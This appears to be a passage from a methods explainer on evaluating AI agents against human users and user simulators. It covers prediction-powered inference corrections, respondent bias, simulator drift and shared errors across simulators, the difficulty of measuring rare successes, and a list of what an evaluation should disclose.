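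Chen, Malhotra and colleagues used prediction-powered inference to compare versions of their coding agent. Only about 5% of sessions had a user rating, so they trained a model to predict the missing ratings. They report that this made confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average. On sessions held out from training, however, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings. By the formula above, that should narrow an interval by about 4% (1 − √(1 − 0.29²)), and a reduction of 39.5% would need a correlation of about 0.8. Reusing the training sessions for the correction could explain the discrepancy, as could better predictions in the groups compared. Until someone resolves it, evaluators shouldn't expect intervals to narrow that much.

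### When the correction gives the wrong answer

The correction estimates how the people in the subset would do on all the tasks. If these people are website testers who succeed 57% of the time, and the hairdressers would succeed 45% of the time, adding more testers only makes the 57% estimate more precise. Weighting the results by age or education helps only if those traits account for the difference.

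Differences can also arise from who responds. In the coding study, users who rated a session had generally sent more messages than those who didn't. An evaluation of novices needs to count people who give up after one message and leave no rating. Recruiting participants in advance and recording an outcome for each, including those who quit, avoids this problem.

Both the bias and the correlation can change with a new agent or interface, so the evaluator has to estimate them again from new human results. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer booking a flight. A simulator may learn how frustrated customers behave from past conversations in which the old agent's unhelpful answers caused the frustration. Labelling a simulated customer "frustrated" may then produce unrealistic behaviour with a new agent that gives better answers.

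The evaluator also cannot replace those new participants with several different simulators. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that models may agree because they share an error. For example, five simulated hairdressers could all know when the tax year starts and agree on a success rate that is far too high. The paper proposes asking people for an estimate when simulators disagree, but notes that this rule also needs checking against human evidence.

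Rare successes are also hard to measure. With 200 participants and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 6% of the success rate if half of them succeed, but about 61% if the true rate is one in a hundred. At that lower rate, there is also a 13% chance that none of the 200 succeeds. Even an accurate average wouldn't show whether at least one novice could succeed, so the evaluator still has to look at individual successes to answer that question.

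### What to disclose

Readers can judge a proxy only if they know what it supplied that a novice might not have. An evaluation should therefore disclose:

- the exact script, altered prompt or persona, who wrote it, and which facts it contained;
- the follow-up rules, how often the evaluator stepped in, and the success rate without those interventions;
- the model and version that played the user, its settings, and whether it could see the correct answer or a list of missing facts;
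- the stopping rule, any limit on exchanges, and how many sessions ended in success, failure or quitting;
- the number of human participants, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, what kind of inexperience they had, and who was excluded;
- for a corrected result, how the evaluator chose the human-tested tasks, the uncorrected score, the correlation, the weight λ and the interval.

Zhou and colleagues recommend checking simulators against people. They report that their τ-bench participants were adults aged 18 to 80, with an average age of 39, and that 44% were women and 34% had a non-White background. The sample was fairly broad, but for a study of novices and receipts it would be more useful to know how many participants had ever kept accounts, how many had used an agent before, and how many gave up.
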